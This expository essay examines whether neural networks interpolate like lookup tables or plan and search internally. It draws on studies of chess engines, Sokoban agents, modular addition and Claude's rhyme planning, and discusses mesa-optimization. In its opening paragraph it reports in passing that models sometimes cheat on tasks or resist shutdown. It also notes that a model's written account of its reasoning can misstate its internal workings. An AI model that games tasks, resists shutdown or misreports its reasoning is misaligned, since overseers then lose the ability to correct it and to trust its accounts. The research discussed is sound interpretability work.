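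Much of the evidence is informal. The author has noticed that models often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to construct a better one. When models cheat on a task or resist shutdown, they seem to the author to be trying one more strategy rather than following a larger plan. The author also asks whether the training process does all the optimizing if the finished model is a case of amortized optimization. That would apply the causal-origin account of a table to a network.

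The post is hopeful about safety because, if a model is a collection of separate circuits, training could find the harmful ones and weaken or delete them one by one. It puts the number of circuits in a trillion-parameter model below a quadrillion, a guess it describes as extremely speculative. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, such a model could hold about 3.6 trillion bits. If the number of circuits were near a quadrillion, each would have less than a hundredth of a bit. The circuits would then have to share nearly all their parts, so deleting one would affect many others.

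Several commenters accepted the general picture but not the conclusions. One argued that shallow circuits can produce almost any behaviour when combined, so it means little to say that each one is harmless. For example, a logic gate with two inputs is a lookup table with four rows, yet engineers can build any digital computer from such gates, including one that runs a planner. In a giant lookup table, by contrast, no row uses another row's output. The word "table" may therefore suit the individual circuits better than the whole model.

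The author also thinks that models are limited because each token they write carries only about ten bits to the next step. A commenter replied that a model can also read its own internal states from earlier positions in the text, which hold far more than ten bits. The author concedes that chains of thought, the long reasoning that many models now write before answering, might make the whole argument irrelevant, because they let a model chain together as many shallow steps as it needs.

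The commenter who raised the point about combining circuits also asked how the post could account for the number helix. Someone answered that shallow circuits can generalize too, since the modular addition network has only one layer. This seems right, because a circuit's depth limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, but one short formula can cover an unlimited number of inputs.

### Interpolation or computation

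All these findings are consistent with the view that networks only interpolate, meaning that they estimate an answer from nearby stored cases. People used to do this with printed tables. If a table gives the square root of 2 as 1.4142 and of 2.1 as 1.4491, the halfway point is 1.4317, very close to the square root of 2.05. But extending the same straight line to 10 gives 4.21 instead of 3.16, whereas Newton's method computes both roots accurately.

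*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a draft note, claims that a language model can do a task if, and only if, it is close enough to tasks in its training data. The note predicts that a model's success will depend more on how common a task is, and less on how difficult it is, than a person's would. For example, it predicts that people would be only somewhat worse at "chmess", chess with slightly different rules, than at chess, and that models would be far worse, but it gives no measurements for this. By contrast, the 2023 post *against llm reductionism* argues that calling language models "just" lookup tables wrongly suggests that they can't handle unfamiliar data, when there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms.

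Whether a network is interpolating depends partly on which problems count as similar. For the modular addition network, 56 + 56 and 56 + 57 look similar, but their answers are 112 and 0, so averaging the answers to nearby problems would sometimes give a badly wrong result. On the network's circle, the rotation from 112 to 0 is the same as the rotation from any other number to the next, so someone could say that the network interpolates there. But the network had to learn the circle during training, and it still has to place the numbers on the circle and combine their angles, which seems to be computation. According to the draft note, models can also do rare tasks that break down into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and naming the capital of Bolivia. If there is no limit on how the parts can be combined, this covers long multiplication and most other algorithms.

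The view is easier to test if we say in advance which problems count as similar. One approach is to alter familiar problems systematically, for instance by writing sums in base nine, where 27 + 15 is 43 because 7 and 5 make one nine and three units. A model that depends on remembered sums would tend to answer 42, but so would a pocket calculator, which computes its answers. The modular addition network would also fail if the modulus changed from 113 to 114. Failure on altered problems therefore shows that a method is narrow, not that it is a lookup table. Success is more informative, provided that the altered problems were not in the training data.

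Nanda and colleagues left out pairs at random, so most of them had close neighbours that the network had seen. A harder test would leave out every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A model that stores its last-digit results would have no entry for this pair and should get the last digit wrong in all such sums, whereas a model that adds by rotating around a circle might not need the entry.

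Altering the network itself measures more directly how much computation its answers share. Overwriting one row in a table of sums changes one answer. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 in the addition circuit should change about 2 per cent of sums, because 2 of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits contain a 6 and a 9. Removing one of the five waves from the modular addition network affects the scores for every sum.

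## Search and planning inside trained networks

The modular addition network neither looks up its answers in a table nor searches for them. Training is a form of amortized optimization, but it might still produce other networks that optimize directly, by generating candidates, evaluating them against an objective represented inside the network and selecting the best. Researchers have mostly looked for this in games, where they know what a planner would have to track.

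### Whether a search would fit

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour short programs, and therefore search when good behaviour is complicated, because a short program that searches for correct responses can replace a long list of them. NicholasKees and janus gave the example of a book of the best chess openings, which a much shorter program could in principle reproduce by working through the consequences of moves. Vendrov objected in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that this argument ignores the computation needed to run the search. The designers fix a network's size and number of steps before training starts, so a shorter program saves nothing, and steps used to compare options can't be used for anything else. He expected inner search mainly where there are few shortcuts to learn, as in randomly generated mazes.

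Millidge also doubted that a powerful optimizer would fit in a forward pass, in which the input goes through each layer once. There is no loop, and nothing obvious to support the branching that a tree search needs. NicholasKees and janus add that a layer can't pass its result back to itself, so a network that has to evaluate positions at several stages must learn to do so separately for each stage. A commenter on Millidge's post replied that he was assuming a direct optimizer must look like a textbook tree search. The commenter argued that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that networks without loops can compute a very wide range of things.

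The taxi example supports the commenter. Suppose the station starts with the number 0 and every other junction with a huge number. For every junction, each round adds the length of each road leaving it to the number at the road's far end, then replaces the junction's number with the smallest total if that total is lower. After 19 rounds, all twenty junctions have their shortest distance to the station. A few layers can carry out a round for every junction at once, so a network with well under a hundred layers could take in the current road lengths and find the best routes without a loop, comparing alternatives by an explicit measure. But somebody has to choose the number of rounds in advance, and a route through a town of 10,000 junctions might need hundreds. Millidge's point therefore limits how far a search can go in one pass, but doesn't rule out search.

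### Grandmaster chess without a tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's skill a network could learn. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that uses search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time at 50 milliseconds per move. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on these examples. To choose a move, their program runs the transformer once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

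The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes networks designed specifically for playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these do better at a similar size with less computation.

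Some of the program's weaknesses arise because its only input is the current position. It can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would allow a draw. It can also fail to finish a won game. The training data give every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in five scores the same as a mate in three, and the program may keep switching between plans. Ruoss and colleagues added workarounds for both problems. For the second, the program used Stockfish when the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, so its play in those positions relied partly on search. A chess master who reviewed its games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

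A table of the training examples couldn't play like this, because it would have no row for most new positions. Only 14.7 per cent of the positions in a sample of new games had appeared in training, mostly from the openings, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had. The transformer probably couldn't hold such a table either. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store just under a billion bits, or about one bit for every 16 training examples.

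The program as a whole carries out a small search. The transformer estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program selects the move with the highest estimate. Like the taxi's distance program, the chess program looks one step ahead and relies on stored judgement for the rest. This doesn't tell us how the transformer arrives at an estimate. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that deeper networks might carry out more steps of a search. In a test of smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, a 16-layer network solved 81 per cent of puzzles and a two-layer network solved 55 per cent, but a 32-layer network did no better than the 16-layer one. Extra depth helps with many kinds of computation, so this is weak evidence of search. The researchers also say that the transformer approximates Stockfish's search algorithm, but they measured how well it approximates Stockfish's answers,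 which another method might also produce.

### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, combines a tree search with a network that suggests moves to try. The network learned to predict which moves such searches favour. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A planner would need to consider the rook's move before choosing the knight's.

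The network has a separate list of numbers for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could look for signs of the rook's move at h4. They changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activity for one square into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square of the player's follow-up move reduced support for the correct first move by an average equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the follow-up square, the first move's square and the altered square, the most sensitive square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.

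Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. It has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares, including each square paired with itself. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two moves' squares had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Cutting it generally had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. Other components link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Blocking the links that would show what the piece could do from its future square had a similarly large effect in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activity. It identified the follow-up move's square 92 per cent of the time, compared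 with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

So the network represents a future move, seems to take its consequences into account, and uses the result. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and leave open whether it is search, because they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. They chose positions where look-ahead was likely to matter.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which it gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the follow-up square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it chose between them based on where each one led. Cruz also found traces of the player's fourth move, though the probe's accuracy was low for that move. But the connection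 that Jenner and colleagues found mattered mainly in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in others. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirmed the look-ahead but found that the network doesn't always act on it. They fed each layer's activity directly to the output stage to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, this produced the right move at an earlier layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead still worked in the failed puzzles, where a probe could identify the follow-up move up to 79 per cent of the time. But the last layers shifted towards safe moves,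 and 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activity in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72 per cent of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

The network's second output estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. The network therefore has something like an explicit objective, but its choice of move doesn't consistently follow it. The network doesn't seem to have been trained to choose this way. Sandmann and colleagues gave these puzzles to the tree search that produces the training data, and the search devoted an average of 93 per cent of its effort to the right move.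 The failures are part of the network's amortization gap, because its preference for safety works well in most games but leads it to the wrong move in these exceptions.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Several researchers have studied a type of network that runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. Millidge's doubt about networks without loops therefore doesn't apply to it. The network learned to play by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game.

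In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. The probes used only the network's activity for that square, and did far better than similar probes that were given the board itself. The predicted pushes formed paths from boxes to targets, and several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the player by changing the plan in the network's activity.

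In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a similar network on difficult levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. To alter a plan, they changed the activity at a box's square just enough for the probe to predict a different direction. The box then moved in that direction 49 per cent of the time. The figure was 82.5 per cent when success required only that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level.

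The network was also given extra time by being shown the same board repeatedly before it could move. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and its plan became longer and more accurate. A table with one row per board would not benefit from extra steps. Without them, the network's player sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo, and the plan changes 60 per cent faster while the player is circling.

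A plan doesn't have to come from a search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as selecting among several complete or partial plans by their predicted outcomes. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the network's benefit from extra time was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

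*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of the network's weights, found something closer to search. It divided the network's internal state into 96 grids, each the size of the board, and found that 59 of them store planned paths. A high number on a square in a "right" grid, for example, means that a box there will go right. Erasing what the 59 path grids carried over from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Some weights extend a path by one square, and others make it turn. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps so that another route can emerge. If two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

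The network therefore selects among candidates, though these are pieces of a path rather than whole plans. It also evaluates them to some extent, because a path that runs into a wall loses strength. The network represents where the targets are, but nobody has shown that it contains a score for complete plans or an explicit objective that it maximizes. It uses the same weights to build paths to targets anywhere on the board, whereas the taxi's 400-row table needs separate rows for each destination. Although it was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, the network also solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

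### A rhyme chosen in advance

There is also some evidence that language models plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also tested the model on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

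The model had therefore selected an ending in advance and generated earlier words that led to it. It had at least two candidates, and changing which one was active changed the whole line. But the experiment doesn't show that the model compared the two words against an objective and selected the better one. A stored association between sounds and words could have supplied both, much as the addition circuit has an entry for 6 and 9, and the model could have used the more strongly associated word.

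### Reasoning in writing

A language model that writes out its reasoning has a loop, even if its network doesn't, because each new token is added to the text that the model takes as its next input. Millidge noted in 2022 that an optimizer might form across many forward passes even if one couldn't form within a single pass. If each pass allows 100 sequential steps, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to 100,000.

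Suppose someone asks a model to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each of them once. The model might write that 4 + 7 + 8 + 8 is 27, which is too high, and that 4 × 7 − 8 − 8 is 12, which is too low. It might then find that 8 ÷ 8 is 1, 7 − 1 is 6, and 6 × 4 is 24. This text meets all four conditions. The calculations are candidates, the model checks each one against 24, it keeps the one that works, and the objective is in the question.

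Each step of a search can be simple enough for a shallow circuit or a small table. Turing showed in 1936 that a machine with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape can carry out any computation that a modern computer can, including a planner's. The table specifies only the next step, but applying it repeatedly to the tape can produce a search. So a fixed network might do no search in any single pass and still be part of a system that searches.

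Sandmann and colleagues apply this idea to reasoning models, which are trained to write chains of thought. Following the AI researcher François Chollet, they describe the model as guiding a search through possible chains. Training rewards chains that lead to a correct answer, so the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. Leela's network learns from its tree search in much the same way. In both cases, direct optimization provides the examples for the next round of amortized optimization.

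A programmer can also put the search outside the model by having the model write ten answers to a question, scoring them with a second network, and returning the best. This is direct optimization, and the candidates, scores and selection can all be inspected. A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that the programmer could use the same scores to train the model to give a good answer on the first try, which would be amortized optimization.

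It is harder to tell whether a single chain of reasoning is a search. Bush and colleagues compare their Sokoban network's changes of plan to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that sometimes stops to correct itself mid-solution. In Sokoban they changed the plan and saw the player's behaviour change, but the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 relies on what the model writes. That isn't enough, because a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds didn't match its internal workings. An experimenter could edit a trial in the written reasoning, changing "27, which is too high" to "24, which is right", and see whether the model stops there. If the final answer stays the same no matter how she edits the trials, they probably didn't produce it.
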